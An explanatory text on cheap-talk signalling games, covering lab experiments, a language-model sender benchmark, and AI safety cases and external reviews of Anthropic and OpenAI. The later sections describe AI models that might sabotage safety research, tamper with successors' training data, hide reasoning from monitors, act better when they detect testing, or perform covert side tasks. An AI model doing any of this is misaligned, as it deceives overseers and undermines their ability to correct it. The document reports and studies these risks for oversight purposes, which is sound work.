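The theory so far assumes that senders and receivers work out their best strategies and correctly anticipate each other. To test whether people do this, experimenters give students the two roles, show the sender a secret number and pay both according to what the receiver does. As Crawford and Sobel predicted, senders in these experiments convey less information when their bias is larger. But they usually convey more than they would in any equilibrium, and receivers often believe them too readily.

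### Students with secret numbers

The figures below come from *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang 2003), the working paper version of Cai and Wang (2006). The subjects were mostly UCLA undergraduates. In each round, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal odds and showed the number to the sender. She told the receiver "The number I received is" followed by one of the five numbers. To be vague, she could name several numbers and let the computer pick one to send. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9.

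The receiver earned the maximum of 110 points if his choice equalled the secret number, and the sender earned the maximum if his choice exceeded it by a fixed amount, her bias, which both knew. Each student's earnings fell increasingly fast as the choice moved away from their own ideal. No two students met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

The possible numbers are 2 apart, so a sender with a bias of 0.5 can reveal the exact number in equilibrium. With a bias of 1.2, she can reveal only whether the number is below 4. With a bias of 2, she can reveal only whether it is 1, and with a bias of 4, she can reveal nothing about it.

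The table gives the correlations between the secret number, the message and the receiver's choice. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise exactly in step, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Each cell gives the prediction of the most informative equilibrium, followed by the actual result.

| Bias | Secret number and message | Message and choice | Secret number and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
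| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

All three correlations fall as the bias rises. But when the bias is 1.2 or more, messages convey more about the secret number than theory predicts, which economists call overcommunication. Even with a bias of 4, when messages should convey nothing, their correlation with the secret number is 0.39.

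The last column shows that better messages did not always lead to better choices. With biases of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' choices followed the secret number less closely than they would in equilibrium. In equilibrium, both sides share an understanding of what each message means, but these students did not. Some senders told the truth and others exaggerated, and receivers could not tell which kind of sender they had.

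Cai and Wang found the same pattern when they changed how steeply earnings fell, restricted the messages, or gave the sender only a noisy signal of the number. In a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4, behaviour did not clearly move towards equilibrium. Blume and colleagues report overcommunication in experiments going back to the 1990s. They mention one exception, a study by Antonio Cabrales and colleagues in which subjects could trade information in a market and communicated too little.

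### Receivers who would have done better not to listen

With a bias of 4, receivers got more information than the theory allows, but they earned 65.8 points on average. They could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

Receivers lost because they misread the messages. When a receiver heard "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and 7 or 9 in the remaining 11%. Under the experiment's payment rule, a receiver who responded by choosing 3 would have earned about 80 points on average, compared with about 70 for taking the message literally.

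*A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalyzes Cai and Wang's data to test a prediction they did not examine. In equilibrium, a receiver's average choice is the same as if he had heard nothing, which in this experiment is 5 at every bias. With a bias of 1.2, for example, he chooses 2 in two fifths of cases and 7 in the rest, which averages to 5. The paper finds that receivers' average choices differed from 5 in every version of the experiment.

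In the laboratory, receivers failed to correct for senders' exaggeration on average, even though their screens showed the size of the bias. This is a more serious failure of the theory than overcommunication, because a receiver who understands how senders behave can make this correction even if he can't recover the secret number.

### How many steps ahead people think

One explanation for overcommunication is that people reason about each other for only a step or two. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. It works like this in Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4:

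- With no steps, a sender tells the truth and a receiver believes what he hears.
- With one step, a sender expects belief, so she names the number that she wants the receiver to choose. She says "5" when the number is 1, "7" when it is 3, and "9" when it is higher. A receiver who reasons one step expects this and subtracts 4.
- With two steps, a sender expects the receiver to subtract 4, so she always says "9".

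This explains why 1 and 5 were the two most common numbers when senders said "5". Truthful senders say "5" when the number is 5, and senders who reason one step say it when the number is 1.

Cai and Wang matched about three quarters of their subjects to one of these patterns or a similar one. Blume and colleagues note that only a few were plain truth-tellers, and that most senders who fitted a pattern reasoned one or two steps. The most common message by far was "9".

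Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, sought direct evidence of this reasoning by recording where senders looked on the screen. They ran a similar game with 60 Caltech students, using numbers from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, senders nearly always told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 1, a sender in their benchmark equilibrium reveals only whether the number is 1, but in the experiment higher numbers led to higher messages and higher choices, with no sign of this split. With a bias of 2, when messages should convey nothing, the correlations were still around 0.3.

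Wang and colleagues classified 18% of senders as truth-tellers, 25% as reasoning one step and 25% as reasoning two steps. They classified another 14% as responding well to what receivers actually did, and 18% as following the equilibrium.

The eye movements suggest why so few got that far. Senders spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. But the receiver doesn't know the true number, so to predict how he will interpret a message, a sender has to consider every number that could have led to it. Most senders seem to have found it hard to set aside their knowledge of the true number.

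According to the published version, *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), receivers could have earned 16 to 21% more if they had been able to use the senders' eye-tracking data along with the messages.

### Is it honesty?

Another explanation is that people dislike lying, and there is good evidence that many do. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy in which subjects passed up gains that required a lie, although they would accept the same division of money if it did not. In other experiments, subjects privately roll a die and are paid according to the number they report. Many report less than the maximum, even though nobody would lose if they lied.

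Senders' pupils in the Caltech experiment widened more when they told bigger lies. This could be a sign of guilt, or of effort, since a lie takes more working out than the truth. Effort fits better with the finding that senders who paid more attention to the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies on average (0.88, compared with 0.71 for the others), because guilt about harming the receiver should have made them more honest.

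Lafky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations, with 240 students in Hong Kong. A sender sees a colour, blue or green, and can say "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z, and the payoffs depend on his choice and the colour:

| Receiver's choice | Blue: sender gets | Blue: receiver gets | Green: sender gets | Green: receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
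| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The incentives are like those in Mimic, the game in which the sender wants to reveal one state and hide the other. Messages cannot affect the receiver's choice in equilibrium. He always chooses Z and earns 50, but receivers in the main experiment earned 57.6 on average.

When the colour was blue, senders said so 93% of the time. When it was green, they said "Either" 53% of the time, "Blue" 43% and "Green" only 4%. "Either" is literally true whatever the colour, but 92% of the senders who said it had seen green, so receivers who heard it would have earned about 74 by choosing Y. They most often chose Z, which earns 50. Receivers who responded well to all three messages would have averaged about 65, but receivers actually got only about half of the available gain.

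To find out why senders revealed so much, Lafky and colleagues added three things to the design:

- Each student also rolled two virtual dice and reported the lower number, for a payment that rose with the report. Honesty in this task was a poor predictor of how the same student behaved towards a receiver.
- Students sometimes knew that the other side's earnings from a round would not count. Anyone who told the truth out of kindness should have changed her behaviour in those rounds, but the difference was minimal.
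- In most sessions, two students in the same role wrote to each other about what to do before each chose. The computer then carried out one of their two decisions at random, so each had a reason to give the other good advice. Their answers showed that most senders did what was best for them given what they expected receivers to do. Those expectations just weren't the ones that equilibrium requires.

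A second game in the same experiment is also evidence against honesty as the main cause of overcommunication. Each sender announced which of two actions she intended to take, and the receiver gained if he chose the opposite of the action she took. The announcements did not help predict the senders' actions, and receivers earned 30.6, close to the predicted 30. If a general dislike of lying caused overcommunication, it should have made these announcements informative too.

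*Cheap Talk Games*, a replication in Taiwan, had the same subjects play both the Caltech game with five numbers and a simpler one with three. It again found overcommunication, but results were closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. Having fewer numbers makes the reasoning easier, and there is no obvious reason why it should make people less honest.

Honesty also plays a part. Blume and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Wood of a similar game, which estimated that honesty mattered, but less than limited reasoning. Telling the truth can also be strategic. Lafky and colleagues mention an experiment by Matthias Sutter in which many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

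### Is it habit?

People may also bring habits from ordinary life, where they often talk to those who want much the same things. An established way of talking lasted a long time in the experiment mentioned earlier, which Andreas Blume and three colleagues reported in 2001. Senders and receivers first played 20 rounds with common interests, then 40 rounds with the incentives of Mimic. In the last five rounds, senders who gained from being known were still identifying themselves successfully. The others often copied them, but not often enough to make receivers stop believing the message.

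Either habit or level-k reasoning could explain this, since both lead to much the same behaviour. A cleaner test would be to have some groups practise games with common interests and others games with conflicting interests, then compare how they talk in the same new game.

If people only carry their habits into the laboratory, those habits should fade with practice. The evidence is mixed. Cai and Wang saw no clear change over 31 rounds, and Wang and colleagues saw only a slight drift towards equilibrium over 45. The effect was much stronger in an experiment by William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon, which Blume and colleagues describe. Two senders, whose biases the receiver did not know, reported on a number between −100 and 100 but could claim anything from −150 to 150. Receivers did well at first by averaging the two claims. But senders exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication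 gradually broke down.

Limited reasoning is the best supported of the three explanations. This affects how far the results apply elsewhere, because people can learn to reason further ahead or hire someone who already does.

### Two senders, and senders who can commit

In theory, a receiver with two senders can often learn the exact state, but some of the equilibria that allow this depend on implausible beliefs about what a disagreement between the senders would mean. Lai and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice with human participants. The state had a horizontal and a vertical part, each with two possible values. One sender had a reason to be honest about the horizontal part, and the other about the vertical part. Over 50 rounds, receivers with two senders identified the state more often than receivers with only one.

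The experimenters then removed one of the four combinations. Two reports could now together indicate a state that could not occur, and the receiver had to decide how to interpret them. Full revelation was still an equilibrium, but it now relied on the receiver holding implausible beliefs after such reports, and subjects followed it less often. This gives Battaglini's objection to such equilibria some support in practice.

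Senders also needed help working out who should report on what. In the same experiment, full revelation became much more common when each sender could speak only about the part on which she had a reason to be honest. The theory does not explain this, since a sender could choose to restrict herself without being made to. Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson found a similar limit in another experiment that Blume and colleagues describe. Full revelation worked reasonably well when each sender's common ground with the receiver lay along the horizontal or vertical axis, but senders exaggerated in the direction that suited them when it lay along a rotated axis.

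Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested commitment with the game described earlier, in which a sender announces a reporting rule and may get a chance to revise her message. In the version in Frechette (2017), there are two states, and the sender can name either one or send a third message. If she can lie, she can send any of the three messages in either state.

Subjects responded to commitment in the directions that theory predicts. As messages became harder to revise, senders who could lie revealed more and senders who could not lie revealed less. But some senders largely ignored the power to commit, so those who could lie conveyed less than theory predicts and those who could not lie conveyed more. Receivers therefore learned more when false messages were impossible, even in cases where theory predicts no difference.

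### Round prices and stock ratings

Markets provide evidence from people with real money at stake and plenty of practice. Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake and Steven Tadelis studied eBay sellers who list an item at a price and invite lower offers. Listing at $200 instead of $198 makes almost no direct difference to anyone, yet items listed at round prices attracted offers 8 to 12% lower than items at nearby precise prices and were 15 to 25% more likely to sell.

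A round price therefore seems to work as a message that the seller wants a quick sale. To see why patient sellers don't send it too, suppose a precise price sells an item half the time for $200, while a round one sells it 60% of the time for $180. If an unsold item is worth $50 to the seller, her expected gain is 0.6 × $130 = $78 with the round price and 0.5 × $150 = $75 with the precise one. If it is worth $120 to her, she prefers the precise price, which gives her an expected gain of $40 rather than $36. With these numbers, sellers choose the round price when the unsold item is worth less than $80 to them.

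Both kinds of seller are content for buyers to know which kind they are, just as Sally is content for the firm to know her ability when it offers her the job that suits it. The message conveys how keen the seller is to sell. It could not credibly convey the item's quality, because every seller wants buyers to think well of her item.

Stock ratings are closer to such a claim. Wang and colleagues describe Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch during the technology bubble. The bank rated shares from 1 ("buy") to 5 ("sell"), and between 1999 and 2001 Blodget never gave an Internet company a 4 or a 5. While the bank was seeking business from LifeMinders, an online marketing firm, he rated its shares 2 for the coming year and 1 for the longer term. He kept that rating as the price fell from $22.69 to below $5, even though he was disparaging the company in private emails to colleagues.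 Regulators later banned him from the industry for life and fined him millions of dollars.

Caltech students used their scale in a similar way. When senders had a reason to exaggerate, they reported the lowest number in only 8% of rounds, although it should have come up about 20% of the time. An investor who knew that Blodget's scale stopped at 3 could have treated a 3 as a warning, while one who took the official scale literally would have read it as neutral.

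This case became known because it was scandalous, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice was. Wang and colleagues cite broader evidence from studies in 1998 and 1999 that conflicts of interest affect analysts' recommendations. Still, the incentives match those of the bank with credulous clients in the model of lying costs.

### Eight language models as senders

In a study published in June 2026, Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran a version of the Crawford-Sobel game with language models as senders. Each prompt gave the model the exact state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message without explanation. The researchers tested eight models on the same 200 states at five levels of bias, using prompts that were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. Including some further tests, they made 39,569 calls to the models.

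To measure how much the messages conveyed, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how far a message reduced uncertainty about which bin held the state. On their normalised measure, 1 means that the message settles the question and 0 means that it gives no information:

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
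| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which ignored the required format in 16% of its answers.

Language models' messages, like people's, convey less information as the bias rises but still more than in equilibrium, and the gap is much larger for the models. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias, and did not report intervals. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructions to maximise payoff produced almost the same results as instructions stressing honesty.

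A report of 0.72 when the state is 0.60 is what a sender who reasons one step would send, rather than an honest report. She names the action she wants and hopes the receiver will believe her. Some students told the truth and others exaggerated by different amounts, which made their messages hard to interpret. Nearly all the models exaggerated by the same amount, so anyone who knew that amount could subtract it and recover the state.

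The receiver in this benchmark was a statistical procedure fitted afterwards to each model's own messages, so it cancelled out any consistent exaggeration. A sender facing such a receiver does best to reveal everything, because vagueness only adds to her loss. With a bias of 0.12, her loss is 0.0144 under full revelation and 0.0496 in the equilibrium with two intervals. The results therefore don't show what the models would do if vagueness reduced their loss, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out. Nor do they show what messages a model would send once it learned that the receiver was subtracting its bias. A student who reasoned two steps would respond by exaggerating twice as much.

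### Hints, and a decoder that misread them

The benchmark also tested whether the models could play the most informative equilibrium when the prompt gave the number of intervals it has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20 to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with at least 84% at every bias. The other four models almost never named a correct interval. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

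A model might produce the right intervals because it worked them out or because it had seen the formula in its training data. To test this, the researchers gave a false hint, naming two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated the true intervals in 9 to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5, which had named correct intervals in 65 to 80% of messages after the true hint, now mostly gave labels that fitted the false one, such as "Interval 9". Its earlier success may therefore have come from following instructions.

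The first analysis of the hint condition had reached a very different conclusion. The procedure standing in for the receiver took the first number in each message and placed all these numbers on one scale, so "Interval 7" became 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" became 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly in 80% of its messages, but the procedure found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues handled each type of message separately, it found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also checked the wording of each message directly, without statistical fitting.

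A message can contain a precise answer that the receiver fails to extract. Students who heard "Either" and chose Z made a similar mistake. In both cases, the receiver would have been responsible for a low communication score.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan in which programs trained by trial and error to act as senders also tend to convey less as their bias grows. These programs learn from what receivers do, whereas the eight language models got a single prompt and no feedback.

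### Senders with more practice and more to gain

A firm that wants approval for a product differs from all these senders. Average earnings in Cai and Wang's sessions ranged from about $10 to $32, plus $5 for turning up, and the students had an hour or two to learn an unfamiliar game. A firm may have millions of dollars at stake, and it can hire people to plan what it says and study how the same receiver responded to earlier statements. If students reveal too much mainly because they don't think far enough ahead, a firm should make that mistake less often.

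Dislike of lying might not carry over to firms either. In the experiments, the student who saw the number usually sent the message herself. In a firm, one employee may run the tests, another summarise them and a third sign the summary, so that nobody has to tell a direct lie. But firms also have reasons for honesty that the experimenters deliberately removed. They deal with the same people repeatedly and can be penalised for false statements. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters more.

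The receivers' mistakes may be more likely than the senders' openness to carry over outside the laboratory. Students trusted messages too much even when they knew the sender's exact bias and the odds of every state, which receivers elsewhere rarely know. Professional receivers may be more sceptical, but scepticism alone isn't enough, because a receiver in Cai and Wang's game who ignored every message would have avoided the losses from credulity but missed the information the messages contained.

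The form of the messages matters too. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* points out that most laboratory experiments limit senders to literal statements of the hidden value, and that experiments with single numbers leave out much of what ordinary language can do. A firm, for example, can write a long report and choose what to emphasise and what to leave out. That freedom can help the sender, as it did for the students who said "Either", because most receivers failed to draw the obvious conclusion. In Wood's experiment, however, receivers learned more when senders could send imprecise messages.

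The results for language models are even less representative of how firms behave. Assigning a model a payoff in a prompt does not give it anything to gain, and each call in the benchmark was a single exchange with no consequences. A firm that used a model to write its reports would choose the model, its instructions and the evidence it was given. The firm could also generate 100 drafts and send the most favourable. Even if the model usually disclosed the information it had, the receiver would see only the draft the firm picked.

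## What a safety case contains and what a regulator can check

The manufacturer in the earlier examples could only call her product safe or unsafe. A company that wants to run a nuclear plant has to give the regulator a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write similar documents about their models. A regulator can check some parts of these documents by reading them carefully and other parts by running his own tests. The theory of cheap talk applies only to the remaining parts, for which he has only the developer's word.

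### From design rules to arguments

Regulators used to write rules for how to build things, such as how thick the wall of a pressure vessel must be, and then check whether companies had followed them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it did not push companies to ask what else might go wrong. With a safety case, the company must convince the regulator that the system is safe, and until then the regulator treats it as unsafe.

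*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and British regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Companies also write safety cases in aviation and defence.

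The approach suits a new technology, since nobody yet knows which design rules would make it safe. But it lets the party that wants approval choose the argument and most of the evidence.

### An argument that a model is too weak to do much harm

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model with four components:

- The scope describes the model and how people will use it. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an automated monitor reports suspected misuse to staff. The case expires once the model has improved by more than a stated allowance.
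- The objective is a chance below one in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The developer lists the capabilities that would make one possible, known as red lines, and claims that the model has none of them.
- The evidence includes test results with the code that produced them, expert opinions on where to draw the red lines, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. It also includes a forecast of how much later improvements could add.

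No test can show directly that the model meets this objective, so the claim that it does depends on the argument. To be 95% confident from observation alone that such events happen less than once in 10 million years, someone would have to watch the system for about 30 million years without seeing one.

One red line might be the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, published a template for this part of the argument in 2024. It has four steps, illustrated here with a made-up example:

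1. The developer lists ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. It might enable an unskilled attacker to break into a power company's network.
2. For each of these, she picks tasks that she can safely use as a stand-in, such as breaking into a practice network.
3. She decides how to test the model, including what tools it gets and how many attempts.
4. She reports the results. If the model fails the tasks, she concludes that it lacks the skills, that attackers would gain little from it, and that the risk is acceptable.

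A good case also states the reasons to doubt each step, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the list of attacks may be incomplete, a real attack may be easier than the practice one, or the testers may not have got the model to perform as well as it can.

This kind of argument works only for models that are weak enough. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The developer of such a model must argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

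### Sorting the contents

What an outsider can check varies a lot from one part of the case to another:

| Part of the case | In the cyber example | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | Whether failing the practice tasks implies that attackers would gain little | The document |
| Repeatable test results | How many practice tasks the model completes | The model and the tasks |
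| Results that depend on method or effort | The claim that nobody could get more out of the model | The full method, and at least as much skill, time and computing power as the developer used |
| Internal facts | What the training data contained, what incidents occurred, whether staff objected | Records and staff, and some assurance that nothing is missing |
| Expert judgement | Which capabilities count as red lines | Other experts, who may disagree |

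A regulator can check the logic of a safety case without the developer's cooperation. Feakins and colleagues found a fault in the cyber template just by reading it. The template cites evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Rerunning the tests can prove that a model is able to break into the practice network, but not that it is unable to. The developer has the same problem as the conscript whose slow running doesn't prove that he can't run faster, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

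Suppose the model succeeds in 2% of attempts. If the developer gives it ten attempts, there is an 82% chance that it fails them all, in which case she can honestly report that it never succeeded. A regulator who repeats the same ten attempts will probably get the same result. With 100 attempts, there is an 87% chance of at least one success. So reproducing her results doesn't confirm that the model is incapable of the task, and the regulator may need to run more attempts than she did to show that it is capable.

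Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Rerunning the test would then reproduce the same result.

Internal facts are hard to check because an outsider who verifies one record can't easily verify that there are no others. If the developer reports two incidents, the regulator can investigate both and still not know whether there was a third. When the developer relies on expert judgement, the regulator can check which experts were asked and what they answered, but not whether they were right.

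Claims that the regulator still can't verify after all these checks are cheap talk, unless the developer would suffer later for a false statement, for instance because the law punishes it. These claims may be a small part of the document, but they can still determine whether its conclusion holds, because the conclusion fails if any essential step fails. Accurate test scores give the regulator no reason to believe that the developer tried hard to get higher ones, just as an agency's accurate invoices for equipment gave the legislature no reason to trust its estimate for labour.

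### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct and prevented the loss.

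Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so work on the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how much work remained. Anyone with access to the aircraft could have checked the part of the case containing the main danger by inspecting the duct, but checkable evidence restrains the sender only if somebody checks it.

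Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as favorable. Psychologists call this confirmation bias and have documented it in many experiments. Leveson proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

A developer with confirmation bias may sincerely believe her own safety case, so rewarding honesty would not be enough to correct it. In the cheap-talk models, by contrast, the sender knows the truth and may hide it.

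There is also little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies exist, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Stronger evidence is hard to gather because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object mainly to how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case before they build the system and update it until they retire the system. Airlines trust an aircraft because its designers reduced known dangers at every stage, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly argue in their safety cases that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to what engineers call paper safety, where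 the document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made.

The timing of a safety case affects what a regulator can check. If a developer records her decisions about training data and methods as she makes them, she can't easily tailor the record to a conclusion she reaches later. But if she writes the case after testing, she already knows which facts would help it.

### Challenge, confidence and risk reports

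The usual reply to these criticisms is that someone independent should challenge the case, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. That reviewer also needs the time and motivation to look for faults. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it signed off the work when it should not have.

Another reply is for the developer to state how confident she is in each claim. If she is 95% confident in each of the four steps of the cyber argument, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be about 81% confident in all four together. The figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Stating these figures exposes weaknesses that a confident summary would hide, but the percentages are judgements that the regulator can't verify.

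The regulator can verify predictions, however. If the developer says in advance which tasks her next model will be able to do, he can later compare the forecast with the results. After a few models, he will know how far he can trust her stated confidence.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that AI companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would review the evidence about how much catastrophic risk the company poses now and in the near future. Greenblatt thinks researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will be less likely to look for signs of danger. He also expects many companies to write poor safety cases, and doubts that pointing this out would lead anyone to take strong action. A company could still include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

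A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that changing the name would hardly make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. The proposal has a precedent in Haddon-Cave, who wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for much the same reason. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risks throughout development, so they think Greenblatt's objection applies to how AI researchers use safety cases, not to the method itself.

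A risk report may well reduce confirmation bias, because the developer has to present evidence on both sides. It does less to prevent deliberate omission. A developer who wants approval can leave an unfavorable fact out of a risk report or a safety case, and the regulator will struggle to notice that it is missing.

### What reviewers found inside Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial version of such a report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Bowman and colleagues concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, secretly spoil safety research or tamper with the training data of its successors.

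METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers beyond the public version: the full text, an internal critique of it, sample data from Anthropic's tests, and written answers to a checklist of assumptions.

One of those answers may have been wrong. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's monitors rely partly on reading it. If training punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasons. Anthropic first told METR that its training had involved a negligible amount of this kind of pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have settled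 this by testing the finished model, so it depended on Anthropic to recheck its own records.

Part of the argument that Claude Opus 4 lacked dangerous abilities relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into it than into earlier models, after allowing for better methods. Anthropic explained how it had made the estimates, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

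A later report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, relied more on judgement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects that the main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which would not reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

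The public version of that report had five redactions, and METR thought they made little difference to its conclusions. But Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers mattered. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff then did a basic check of that 4%, which reassured METR.

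Anthropic also disclosed flaws in the method of one of its experiments, which probably made the model look better at covert side tasks than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. A regulator with only the public report could not have made either adjustment.

### What reviewers may publish

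METR's reviews help the public only as far as METR is free to report what it finds. METR can't publish Anthropic's answers to the 2025 checklist. Anthropic also had the right to check METR's review for confidential information, though it made no changes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model and its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

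An assessment of four companies earlier that year had looser terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report, but each could remove non-public information about itself and could withdraw without a public announcement. Readers could not have treated a withdrawal as bad news, because they would not have known about it. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements.

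Deeper access has not always led to more disclosure. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI and test how it monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

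Later that year, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR called its access unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

### A gap that the developer had missed

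Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. A full outside review is required only if the report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

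The August 2026 report corrected an earlier one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts later. It found no clearly concerning misuse.

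In its February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed then from very low to low. In Sobel's terms, the original rating was not a lie if the company did not know about the gap. A regulator could have read the argument closely, rerun every test and questioned honest staff without learning about the gap, unless he thought to ask whether the filters covered every way of using the models.

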